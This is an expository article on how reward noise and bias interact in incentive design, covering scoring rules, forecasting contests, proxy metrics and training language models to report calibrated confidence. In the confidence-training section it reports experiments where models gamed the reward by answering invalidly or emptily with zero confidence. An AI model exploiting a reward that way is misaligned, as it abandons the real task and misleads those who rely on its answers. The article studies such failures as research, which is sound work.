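# Reward Noise and Correct Incentives: When a Noisy but Correct Reward Loses to a Biased, Steadier One

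## What the average of a reward does and what its noise does

In economics and machine learning, a reward is a payment or score that depends on what an agent does. A designer sets it to get more of some behaviour. The agent may be a person, such as an employee on commission or a contestant in a forecasting tournament, or a computer model trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. The average of the reward, taken over luck and measurement error, determines which behaviour earns the highest total reward in the long run. The more the reward varies around that average because of luck and error, the more repetitions it takes before that behaviour reliably earns the most.

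A designer can get the average reward right and still see poor results, because the agent receives a limited number of rewards and much of the variation between them is chance. A steadier measure that is slightly wrong on average may then do better. People who run product experiments are familiar with this choice. In *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, Ting and Hung (2025) write that once the methods that reduce noise without adding bias run out, reducing it further often means accepting some bias. They consider it incomplete to equate being unbiased with being correct.

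Six terms recur in what follows. The marking of student essays gives an example of each, with a designer who wants well-argued essays.

- A *correct incentive* is a reward whose expected value is highest for the behaviour the designer wants. Marks that rise on average with the quality of the argument are one, even if the examiners are erratic.
- A *biased reward* is a reward whose expected value ranks some behaviours wrongly, however precisely anyone measures it. Marks for word count are biased, though a computer counts words without error.
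- A *biased estimator* is a calculation from samples whose average misses the quantity it estimates. A board that drops the highest of five marks before averaging gets a figure that is too low on average, though the marks themselves are sound.
- *Reward noise* is variation in the reward for the same behaviour, from luck, sampling or measurement error. One examiner gives an essay 62 and another gives the same essay 70.
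- *Reward spread* is variation in reward between the different outputs of one policy, a policy being the agent's rule for choosing what to do. A student's careful essays earn 70 and the same student's hasty ones earn 50.
- The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the difference in expected reward between two behaviours, divided by the standard deviation of the noise in that difference. If careful argument adds 2 marks in expectation and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is 0.2.

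Noise and spread are easy to confuse because both are variances of a reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "reward variance" to mean the spread, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. They warn against confusing it with the variance of gradient estimates, which is what "variance" more commonly means in reinforcement learning. The spread can be large even when the reward has no noise, and training slows down when the spread is very small.

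An estimator can also be biased when the reward is correct. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper on training language models, gives a toy example in which sequences of seven symbols, drawn from a three-symbol vocabulary, earn a reward if they contain a target pattern. The task is to estimate how well a new policy would do by taking an old policy's outputs and reweighting them with ratios of the two policies' probabilities. Multiplying only a few ratios together gives a stable estimate that is off on average. With the same reward, multiplying more of them brings the average closer to the truth but makes the estimate noisier.

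### Changes that leave the incentive alone

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes neither its correctness nor its signal-to-noise ratio. If every mark doubles, the expected gap between a good and a bad essay doubles, and so does the noise in that gap. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) makes the point about correctness for forecasters. If a score rewards honest probabilities, so does any bonus proportional to it, but a bonus for passing a threshold generally does not.

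Adding the same constant to every option's reward also does no harm, because the best choice depends only on the differences between rewards. If an examiner gives everyone five marks too many, those differences stay the same. Noise that the options share cancels too, as when an examiner's bad mood takes eight marks off both essays. This is why the ratio above uses the noise in the difference.

In a task with several steps, adding one point to the reward at every step can change the best policy, because an agent that can end the task early now gains by prolonging it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue transformations of a reward and what each one preserves. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Here s is the current state, s′ is the next, γ is the discount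 on future reward, and Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. When these discounted additions are summed over a whole run, they cancel except for the starting state's term, which no policy can alter. A designer can also change the reward for each chance outcome of an action, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. For example, replacing a certain reward of 1 with a coin flip between 0 and 2 leaves the best policy unchanged, and all the harm comes from the added noise.

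Some biases act like multiplying every effect by the same factor. Ting and Hung discuss winsorizing, which caps extreme observations and so tends to shrink every measured effect. If the effects halve and the noise falls to a third of its original level, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by half, and decisions improve even though every estimate is too small.

The tests that developers use to compare language models provide evidence that the ratio matters more than either of its parts. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the ranking of small models, each trained on one of 25 collections of text, held for larger models trained on the same collections. Neither the spread of a benchmark's scores nor their fluctuation during training predicted this, but the ratio of spread to fluctuation did, with a correlation of 0.79. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K,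 the paper also replaced the share of right answers with a smoother measure, the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 and agreement between small and large models from 46% to 77%. However, agreement was calculated by ranking both sizes on the same metric, so the gain does not establish that the smoother measure would rank models as the share of right answers does.

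### Three costs of noise

A learner pays for noise in samples. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, study an agent that draws rewards from several options to find the best. Take two options with normal noise of standard deviation σ, where the agent knows both means but not which option has which. A test with a preset number of draws needs on the order of

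8σ² / (μ₁ − μ₂)² · log(1/δ)

draws to keep the chance of error below δ. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, that is about 3,700. Half the gap, or twice the noise, means four times as many. Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices would save three quarters of the draws in this setting, but the advantage disappears once the agent does not know the means.

A risk-averse person values noisy pay at less than its average. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives this discount as ½rα²σ², where α is the worker's share of measured output, σ² is the variance of the noise in that measure, and r is the worker's aversion to risk. If r is 0.001 per dollar, pay with a standard deviation of $1,000 is worth $500 less to the worker than its average. The discount grows with the square of α, so raising the worker's share increases it even though the signal-to-noise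 ratio stays the same.

Noise also makes a contest pick the wrong winner. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. Between two forecasters, the better one usually wins. Someone with a typical error of 5 points beats someone with 10 about 77% of the time. Among all 300, however, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best all made nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate forecasters varied more, and a few were lucky enough to score better. The result depends on the best being very good. When Aldous started the range of errors at 15 points, better forecasters did win more often, though still less reliably than one might guess. The model also assumes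 that contestants err independently, which people who read the same news probably do not.

Asking more questions makes the better forecaster more likely to win, but the improvement is slow. MacKay calculates that when the true probabilities are near one half, a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points still beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. A prize for first place adds another problem because it is a threshold bonus. Contestants in second or third place near the end do best to exaggerate their forecasts and hope to get lucky, so the prize turns a correct incentive into a biased reward.

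### When the biased measure has the smaller error

Suppose a designer wants to estimate some quantity, say the true difference in value between two behaviours, and has two ways to measure it. One is unbiased, with noise of standard deviation s per sample. Averaged over n independent samples, its expected squared error is s²/n. The other misses by a fixed amount b and has noise of standard deviation t. Since the noise averages to zero, the cross term between bias and noise drops out, and the expected squared error is b² + t²/n. The biased measure is the better one when

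b² + t²/n < s²/n, that is, when n < (s² − t²)/b².

With s = 1, t = 0.2 and b = 0.1 the crossover comes at 0.96/0.01 = 96 samples.

| Samples | Squared error, unbiased | Squared error, biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0500 |
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0116 |
| 96 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0101 |

Halving the bias moves the crossover to 384 samples. Halving the noise of the biased measure moves it only to 99, so once a measure is fairly steady, making it steadier gains little. More data does not reduce the bias b. Similarly, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that, for a standard reinforcement learning method, averaging over more runs shrinks the variance of the update but leaves the effect of a systematic reward error in place.

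The formula assumes independent samples. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. If the errors of k annotators have correlation γ and variance V, the squared error of their average is b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k. The middle term comes from noise but behaves like bias, because adding annotators does not reduce it. The paper applies this to estimating the share of a group, such as women, who would find an online comment toxic. One member's judgment gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that share. A language model's estimate is biased but nearly the same every time, and for women it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's judgments. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, had earlier reported a variance below 0.2 for single AI judges, compared with 0.34 for people.

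A designer usually cares less about squared error than about choosing the better behaviour, and a bias too small to reverse the ranking does not harm that choice. Suppose, with the numbers above, that the true gap between two behaviours is 0.3 and the bias shrinks it to 0.2. At 25 samples the unbiased measure picks the worse behaviour about 7% of the time and the biased one almost never does. The biased measure is still less likely to pick wrongly at 400 samples, long past the crossover. If the true gap is instead 0.05, the same bias turns it into −0.05, and more data makes the biased measure less reliable: it is wrong 89% of the time at 25 samples and practically always at 400.

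Both effects appear in A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, grade a substitute metric by the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome the company wants. This grade equals the correlation between the true effects on the substitute and on the outcome, divided by √(1 + noise variance / variance of the substitute's true effects). A noiseless metric with a correlation of 0.8 therefore scores higher than a noisy one with a correlation of 1 whenever the noisy metric's noise variance exceeds 0.56 times the variance of its true effects. Noise variance falls as the sample grows, so the best metric depends on the size of the test.

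*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) applied a similar model to 15 tests at Netflix. The company wanted plays, and clicks were the steadier substitute. The spread of effects relative to noise was about six times as large for clicks as for plays. Deciding on clicks alone had a higher expected return than deciding on plays alone at every test size in the data, up to 25 million users per group. A weighted average of the two did better still, with all the weight on clicks below about 2 million users per group, 52% at 5 million and about 10% at 25 million. In Chou's simulations, when decisions relied on the substitute alone, the share of changes wrongly approved among those with no true effect on the wanted outcome rose with test size, because larger tests detect effects on the substitute more reliably.

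### An agent that responds to the measure

The crossover formula treats b as a constant, which is correct for a single estimate, but bias does more harm when decisions are repeated. Ting and Hung model a product that changes step by step, with a noisy experiment before each step. Under the correct metric, the product eventually fluctuates around its best setting with variance v. Under a substitute that improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor γ, it fluctuates around a setting at distance μ from the best, with the smaller variance v/γ. The substitute does better in the long run if μ² < v(1 − 1/γ). A biased metric can therefore remain better however many experiments follow, as long as each is noisy, but if μ² exceeds v, no reduction in noise will make it better.

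Even in that case the error stays fixed, but an agent that optimizes against the measure can make it grow. In an example of Holmström's, a worker can put effort e₁ into something the employer values and e₂ into something worthless, and the measure is e₁ + e₂. Suppose each kind of effort costs the worker half its square. A worker who receives a share α of the measure then puts α into each, and the measure overstates the value of the work by α. At a share of 0.1 the bias is 0.1, as in the worked example. At a share of 0.5 it is 0.5, and with the same noise the crossover falls from 96 samples to fewer than four.

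## How noisy proper scoring rules are

A designer can reward probability forecasts without bias by using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that scores a forecast after the outcome is known and gives the honest forecast the highest expected score. The incentive is correct for any event and any belief the forecaster holds, as long as someone observes the outcome and records it correctly. (Later sections cover unreliable outcomes and forecasts about actions that people might not take.) The reward is still very noisy, because each question ends in a single yes or no, and one yes is weak evidence that 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

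### Why honesty has the highest expected score

The two best-known rules are the Brier (or quadratic) rule and the logarithmic rule. They score a forecaster who assigns probability q to an event as follows.

| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − q)² | −q² |
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) |

Under both rules, higher scores are better and a perfect score is 0. The worst Brier score is −1, while the log score has no lower limit. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the expected loss from reporting q instead of the true probability p. This loss is (p − q)² under the Brier rule and p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) under the log rule. Both are zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

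A construction that MacKay credits to the statistician Leonard Savage explains why, and also yields every other proper rule. Draw any convex curve H over the probabilities from 0 to 1. A report of q selects the line that touches the curve at q. If the event happens, the forecaster receives the height of that line at 1, and otherwise its height at 0:

S(q,1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q), and S(q,0) = H(q) − qH′(q).

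If the true probability is p, the expected score is the height of the same tangent line at p. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this height is at most H(p), and the forecaster reaches that maximum by reporting p. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) also states the converse, that every proper rule comes from some convex curve. The standard reference for the general theory is a 2007 review by Gneiting and Raftery. For Brier the curve is −p(1 − p), and for the log rule it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

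### How much an honest score varies

Subtracting the second formula from the first gives S(q,1) − S(q,0) = H′(q). The slope of the curve is therefore the swing, meaning the amount that rides on the outcome. An honest forecaster's score takes one value with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

p(1 − p)[S(p,1) − S(p,0)]².

The swing is 2p − 1 under Brier and ln(p/(1 − p)) under the log rule, which gives these standard deviations:

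| True probability | Brier | Log | Half the log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

At 0.5 the outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but the score has no noise because a forecast of 50% gets the same score either way. At 0.99 the log score is nearly five times as noisy as the Brier score, partly because the two use different scales. If the log score is halved so that both rules penalize a small error near 0.5 equally, it is still a little over twice as noisy at 0.99. This is because of the rare miss, which loses 4.6 points before halving. But the halved log score also penalizes a small error at 0.99 about 25 times as heavily as the Brier score does.

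### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 on every question, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while another reports 0.6. Under the Brier score, the first gains 0.07 on the second if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it does not, so the first forecaster's expected lead per question is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The standard deviation of the difference on each question is 0.092. Over n independent questions, the expected lead grows in proportion to n and the noise in proportion to √n. The lead therefore reaches two standard deviations when n = (2 × 0.092/0.01)², or about 336. Even then, the worse forecaster is ahead about 2% of the time.

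Under the log rule, the expected lead is 0.0216 per question, the standard deviation is 0.202, and the required number of questions is about 350. The scores are on different scales, but the number of questions is almost the same because the curvature H″ cancels when the expected lead is divided by the noise. For a small error ε, the expected loss under any smooth proper rule is about ½H″(p)ε², and the noise in the difference is about √(p(1 − p)) · H″(p)ε. Their ratio is about ε / (2√(p(1 − p))) for every smooth rule, so the required number of questions is about 16p(1 − p)/ε². This formula is exact for the Brier rule.

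With larger errors near 0 or 1 the rules do differ, and the direction of the error matters.

| Truth | Report | Questions under Brier | Questions under log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 336 | about 350 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 336 | 308 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 99 | 176 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 475 | 304 |

The log rule exposes overconfidence faster than Brier does, and excess caution more slowly.

The ratio of expected loss to noise also has an upper limit under any proper rule. The expected loss is the gap at p between the curve and its tangent at q. Because the curve is convex, this gap is at most the change in slope times the distance |p − q|. The noise is the change in slope times √(p(1 − p)), so the ratio is at most |p − q|/√(p(1 − p)). This limit is twice the ratio for the Brier score, and separating 0.7 from 0.6 takes at least 84 questions under any proper rule. Most of the noise comes from the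 randomness of the outcome, so reducing it mainly requires asking more questions.

### Subtracting other forecasters' scores

The calculation above compares two people who answer the same questions. A single forecaster's score is noisier, because some sets of questions have more surprising outcomes than others. In the simulated tournament of 100 questions that Aldous uses, a forecaster who knows every true probability has an expected total of 16.75 penalty points under squared error, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Someone who misses every probability by 0.1 has an expected total one point higher, so the standard deviation is nearly twice the difference due to skill.

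Subtracting another forecaster's score on the same questions removes most of this noise. The standard deviation of the weaker forecaster's total falls from about 2.0 to about 0.8 when the perfect forecaster's total is subtracted. Subtraction doesn't change the incentive, because the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the report of the forecaster being scored. However, MacKay warns that dividing by a comparison forecast's score on the actual events makes the rule improper.

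Subtracting a rival's score can also add noise. Under the Brier score, it reduces noise only if the rival's forecast is closer to one's own than 0.5 is. The score of an honest 0.5 forecast has no noise, so subtracting the score of a rival who said 0.6 adds a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtraction also doesn't help pick a winner, because a ranking already depends only on score differences.

### Paying for effort when payments have a cap

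So far, the forecaster already holds a belief, and the score only has to reward reporting it honestly. If forming a better belief takes work, the size of the reward matters as well as its signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling every payment doubles the incentive to do the work, so the problem becomes interesting when payments are capped.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper rule that maximizes a forecaster's expected gain from making an effort when every payment must lie between zero and a cap. Suppose the cap is $10 and a forecaster starts at 50%, but would move to either 60% or 40% with equal probability after an hour of research. A quadratic rule that pays $10 × (1 − squared error) has an expected payment of $7.50 without the research and $7.60 with it, and the extra ten cents is too little to justify an hour's work. The best rule here pays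 $10 if the forecaster names the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. Its expected payment is $5 without the research and $6 with it, a gain of $1, which is ten times the gain under the quadratic rule.

The curve behind this rule is a V with its tip at the starting forecast, and Li and colleagues prove that some V of this kind is always optimal for a single event. To build it, the designer needs to know the average forecast before research, but not the possible results of the research. In the example, the V also reaches the limit on the signal-to-noise ratio given above. It takes 96 questions to distinguish a forecaster who did the research from one who still says 50%, compared with 384 under the quadratic rule.

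This rule gives forecasters no reason to report their exact probability. A forecaster who believes 60% receives the same payment for reporting 51%, 60% or 95%, so honesty only ties for best. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in an arbitrarily small amount of a strictly proper rule breaks the tie with almost no drawback. But a very small amount gives forecasters only a very small incentive to report the exact number, so a designer who needs that number may prefer the quadratic rule.

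If the best rule yields a gain equal to a share c of the cap, the quadratic rule yields as little as c² in the worst case. The example is such a case, with c equal to 0.1 and a quadratic gain of 0.01. The ratio of the best gain to the quadratic gain can grow without limit as c shrinks. But the best rule has this advantage because it is designed for a known starting forecast. Li and colleagues show that no single rule chosen without knowing that forecast can guarantee more than 32c², so the quadratic rule is within a constant factor of the best such guarantee. The quadratic rule also does relatively well when research moves forecasts a long way, because its gain is at least σ times the optimum, where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast after research.

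When someone forecasts several things at once, averaging the separate scores can destroy the incentive to look carefully. The paper's motivating case is peer grading, in which students forecast the marks that staff would give on each element of a rubric. Averaging over n elements makes the total less noisy but limits each element to 1/n of the maximum score. If a careful look has only a 1/n chance of revealing the right mark on any one element, the reward for looking shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Li and colleagues propose letting the student choose, after doing the work, which one element to have scored. This provides at least an eighth of the best possible incentive, although scoring one element gives a noisier grade than averaging many.

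Chen and Yu study a designer who knows only a set of possibilities for what the research might reveal, and who wants the largest gain in the worst case. They cap the honest forecaster's expected payment. A cap on every payment would exclude the log rule, because its penalties have no limit. When the set of possibilities is finite, they can compute the optimal rule efficiently, and its curve consists of straight pieces. They also consider a forecaster who can go on collecting evidence indefinitely. Among smooth rules, the quadratic rule is optimal if they assume only that each further piece of evidence moves the forecast less and less, and the log rule is optimal if the evidence consists of repeated tosses of one coin of unknown bias. Either familiar rule can therefore be justified as a way to motivate effort, depending on how the forecaster learns.

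*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) also uses the coin. The forecaster pays a fixed cost for each practice toss and stops when another toss is no longer worth it. Under every proper rule, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting what they have learned, but the number of tosses they make depends on the rule. The paper uses the shape of each rule to compute an index that ranks rules by the forecaster's average error when tosses are cheap enough, and it identifies the rule that does best on this index.

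### Contests with one prize

Tournaments often have a single prize, and in Aldous's simulation some less accurate forecasters finished ahead of the best ones by luck. If all 100 events have a true probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 penalty points, with no noise. A contestant who says 0.3 or 0.7 at random expects 29 points, with a standard deviation of about 2. With hundreds of such contestants, someone will score three standard deviations below expectation, at about 23, and win. If every contestant instead overestimates probabilities, the most accurate one has a comparatively large chance of winning, because the others all lose together when fewer events happen than expected.

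A single prize also rewards deliberate exaggeration, and not only from contestants who are trailing near the end. If ten contestants all report the true probability of 0.7 on a single question and a draw settles ties, each wins 10% of the time. A contestant who reports 0.71 while the others report 0.7 wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. One who reports 0.69 wins whenever it doesn't, which is 30% of the time, so differing from the others in either direction improves the chance of winning.

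Contestants in the lead are tempted to do the opposite. MacKay recalls leading his department's football forecasting tournament with a few games left and switching to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to secure the win. His new probabilities were almost exactly the bookmakers', which the runner-up turned out to have been submitting all along. MacKay recommends collecting every forecast in advance. That prevents late adjustments, but the ten contestants above exaggerate even though they report at the same time.

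Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, restore honesty with lotteries. For each event, the organizer draws one of the n contestants at random and gives that person a point. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, contestant i receives the point with probability

(1/n) × (1 + i's score − the average score of the others).

The contestants' chances of winning each point always add up to one. Contestant i's chance rises in proportion to i's own score, so under a proper score an honest report gives i the best chance of the point. The contestant with the most points wins the prize. As long as the events are independent, a better chance of each point also means a better chance of the prize, so exaggerating no longer helps.

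The lottery adds a great deal of noise. In the earlier example, where two forecasters report 0.7 and 0.6 and the true probability is 0.7, the better one receives each point with probability 0.505. The expected lead is still 0.01 points per question, but the standard deviation is now 1 instead of 0.092, so a gap of two standard deviations takes 40,000 questions instead of 336. After 336 questions, the better forecaster is ahead about 57% of the time under the lottery and about 98% of the time on raw scores. An organizer who can divide the money avoids this noise by paying everyone in proportion to their scores. If the organizer must name a single winner and contestants would exaggerate only a little, ranking by raw score may well find better forecasters than the honest lottery does. How well people understand such lotteries is also an open question, discussed further in the section on online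 workers.

### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers often train language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and added a Brier term to the reward:

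1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

A model that is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence has an expected score of p² under this reward. The expected score rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

They chose Brier because it is bounded. With the log rule instead, an honest model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly with confidence 0, which earns exactly 0. In general, a reward of λ for correctness removes this incentive if the scoring rule's swing never falls below −λ. Brier's swing never falls below −1, so a reward of 1 is enough, but no reward is large enough for the log rule because its swing has no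 lower limit. That swing also makes the log rule's scores noisy at the extremes.

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and guesses the next one. The instructions also allow an invalid answer with confidence 0. The model trained with the log rule gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. Training with the Brier rule produced a model that was right 34.4% of the time and whose confidence was accurate.

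The collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 |
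| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.07 |

The theoretical objection to the log rule is sound, but in practice a model may never find the trick. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether it does depends on the data and the size of the model. On mathematics problems, the Brier term cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy was 72.7% instead of 72.9%. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.21, which is still large but much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained on correctness alone. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combined reward.

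Boundedness matters less if the confidence reward cannot influence the answer. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, chose the log rule, likening confidence to the size of a bet. Their model answers first, and training treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On CommonsenseQA, which the model had not trained on, calibration error did not improve. *LoVeC* (2025) also uses a logarithmic reward, for confidence in each statement in a long answer, on the grounds that it suits applications where misplaced confidence is risky. Damani and colleagues confirmed that separating the confidence reward from the answer protects accuracy. When they applied a Brier reward alone to the whole output, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers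 with confidence 0, but accuracy stayed at 62.0% when they applied it only to the confidence part.

The log rule needs a limit in practice because ln 0 is infinite, and the form of the limit affects the incentive. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet* that the log score stops being proper if it puts a floor under the probability of the actual outcome. With a floor of 0.001, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 0.2% chance does better on average to report zero. If the event happens, the score is about 0.7 points worse than for an honest report, but if it doesn't, the forecaster avoids the small penalty for giving the event any chance. By the same calculation, reporting zero gives a better expected score than honesty for any event less likely than about 0.27%. Limiting the report itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 is safer, because an honest report then still ties for the best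 expected score.

Some of the noise in these rewards can be removed without adding bias. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* began with a 2025 method that gives the model a risk threshold and rewards it for answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. Drawing a random threshold for each question made training unstable. Asking the model for its confidence and averaging the reward over all thresholds removes this noise, and if the thresholds are uniformly distributed, the average is again correctness plus a Brier term. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also removes the noise from sampling options when the right option is known. A common reinforcement learning method samples an option and rewards it so that the average update equals half the gradient of the Brier score. Computing that gradient directly leads to the same optimum. *ConfTuner*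 (2025) similarly calculates a Brier loss from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible statement of confidence.

Forecasts of real events allow a direct comparison of rules because the whole answer is a probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model separately with each of five proper rules on 7,076 questions drawn from the news, then tested it on 965 others. The spherical rule is another classic proper rule. Of the two beta rules, the first puts most of its weight on low probabilities and the second on probabilities near 0.5. Lower values are better in both columns.

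| Rule used in training | Squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 |

Brier and log performed about equally, as the similar figures of 336 and 350 questions would suggest. The rule that did clearly worse concentrates its weight around 0.5, while only 28.5% of the test events happened. Turtel and colleagues trained only one model per rule, then repeated the Brier and log runs with three random seeds. The small differences in overall performance depended on the seed, but the log-trained model's forecasts still varied less at random, and the Brier-trained model still drew more information from the evidence. The log reward in this experiment had limits of 0.001 and 0.999, so the results provide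 little evidence about how an unlimited log rule would behave.

Ye and colleagues used the Brier score to train a model that searches for news before it forecasts, and reduced its squared error from 0.731 to 0.626 on questions with several possible outcomes. They also found that a widely used training method, group relative policy optimization, can spoil a proper rule. The method samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless, for the same reason that subtracting a rival's score is, but dividing by the standard deviation does harm because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the sampled forecasts cluster around it. A small change in the forecast moves the Brier score by 0.6 times the change after a yes and by 1.4 times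 after a no. Division evens these out, which gives a yes too much weight, and by the formula of Ye and colleagues the best report becomes 84%. Once the forecasts have moved there, the best report becomes 93%, and the process ends only at 100%. In their experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but left how often the top choice was correct largely the same.

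## Paying for answers when the answer key is wrong or missing

A proper scoring rule needs someone to observe each outcome and record it correctly. In practice, the answer key may be a moderator's label, a fellow student's mark or the verdict of a program that checks mathematics answers, and all of these are sometimes wrong. For yes-or-no questions, the key's false-positive rate (FP below) is the share of true noes that it records as yes, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of true yeses that it records as no. How much the key reveals about the truth depends on

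J = 1 − FP − FN.

A perfect key has J = 1. A key with J = 0 accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and a key with J below 0 is misleading. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use to train language models. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%, so its J was about 0.90. A language model judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2%, so its J was about 0.50.

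Suppose a key errs 20% of the time in both directions, so that J = 0.6, and a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. The key's answer will be yes with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. If the designer applies a proper scoring rule to this key, the forecaster does best to report 62% instead of the 70% they believe. The reward is now biased, and asking more questions does not remove the bias. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports 60% scores an average of 0.006 better per question than one who reports the true 70%.

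### Correcting a key with known error rates

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, restore the correct incentive when the designer knows both error rates. Take any proper rule S, where S(a,1) is the score of forecast a if the event happens and S(a,0) is its score otherwise. The forecaster instead receives

- [(1 − FP) · S(a,1) − FN · S(a,0)] / J if the key says yes, and
- [(1 − FN) · S(a,0) − FP · S(a,1)] / J if the key says no.

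If the truth is yes, the key is yes with probability 1 − FN and no with probability FN. When we weight the two payments by these probabilities, the terms in S(a,0) cancel, and the coefficients of S(a,1) add up to [(1 − FN)(1 − FP) − FN · FP]/J = J/J = 1. The average payment is therefore S(a,1), the score against the truth. The same calculation gives S(a,0) when the truth is no. The forecaster does not need to know the error rates, but the key's errors must be independent of the forecaster's information once the truth is fixed.

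The price is a larger swing. Subtracting the second payment from the first leaves [S(a,1) − S(a,0)]/J, so the amount that rides on the key's verdict grows by a factor of 1/J. If z is the verdict, the variance of the payment is

[S(a,1) − S(a,0)]² · Pr(z=1) · Pr(z=0) / J².

The table gives the Brier payments for a forecast of 70% when that is the true probability and the answer key is wrong equally often in both directions. The last column returns to the earlier comparison between forecasters who report 70% and 60%, and gives the number of questions needed for the better one's expected lead to reach two standard deviations.

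| J | Payment if key says yes | Payment if key says no | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.18 | 336 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | −0.62 | 0.32 | 1,047 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | −1.29 | 1.00 | 9,936 |

Payments under the original rule range from −1 to 0, but the corrected payments can fall outside that range. A designer with a capped budget must then scale down all the payments, which also reduces the reward for effort.

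The loss is greatest for events that are nearly certain. If p is the true probability, the factor Pr(z=1)·Pr(z=0)/J² equals

p(1 − p) + [p · FN(1 − FN) + (1 − p) · FP(1 − FP)] / J².

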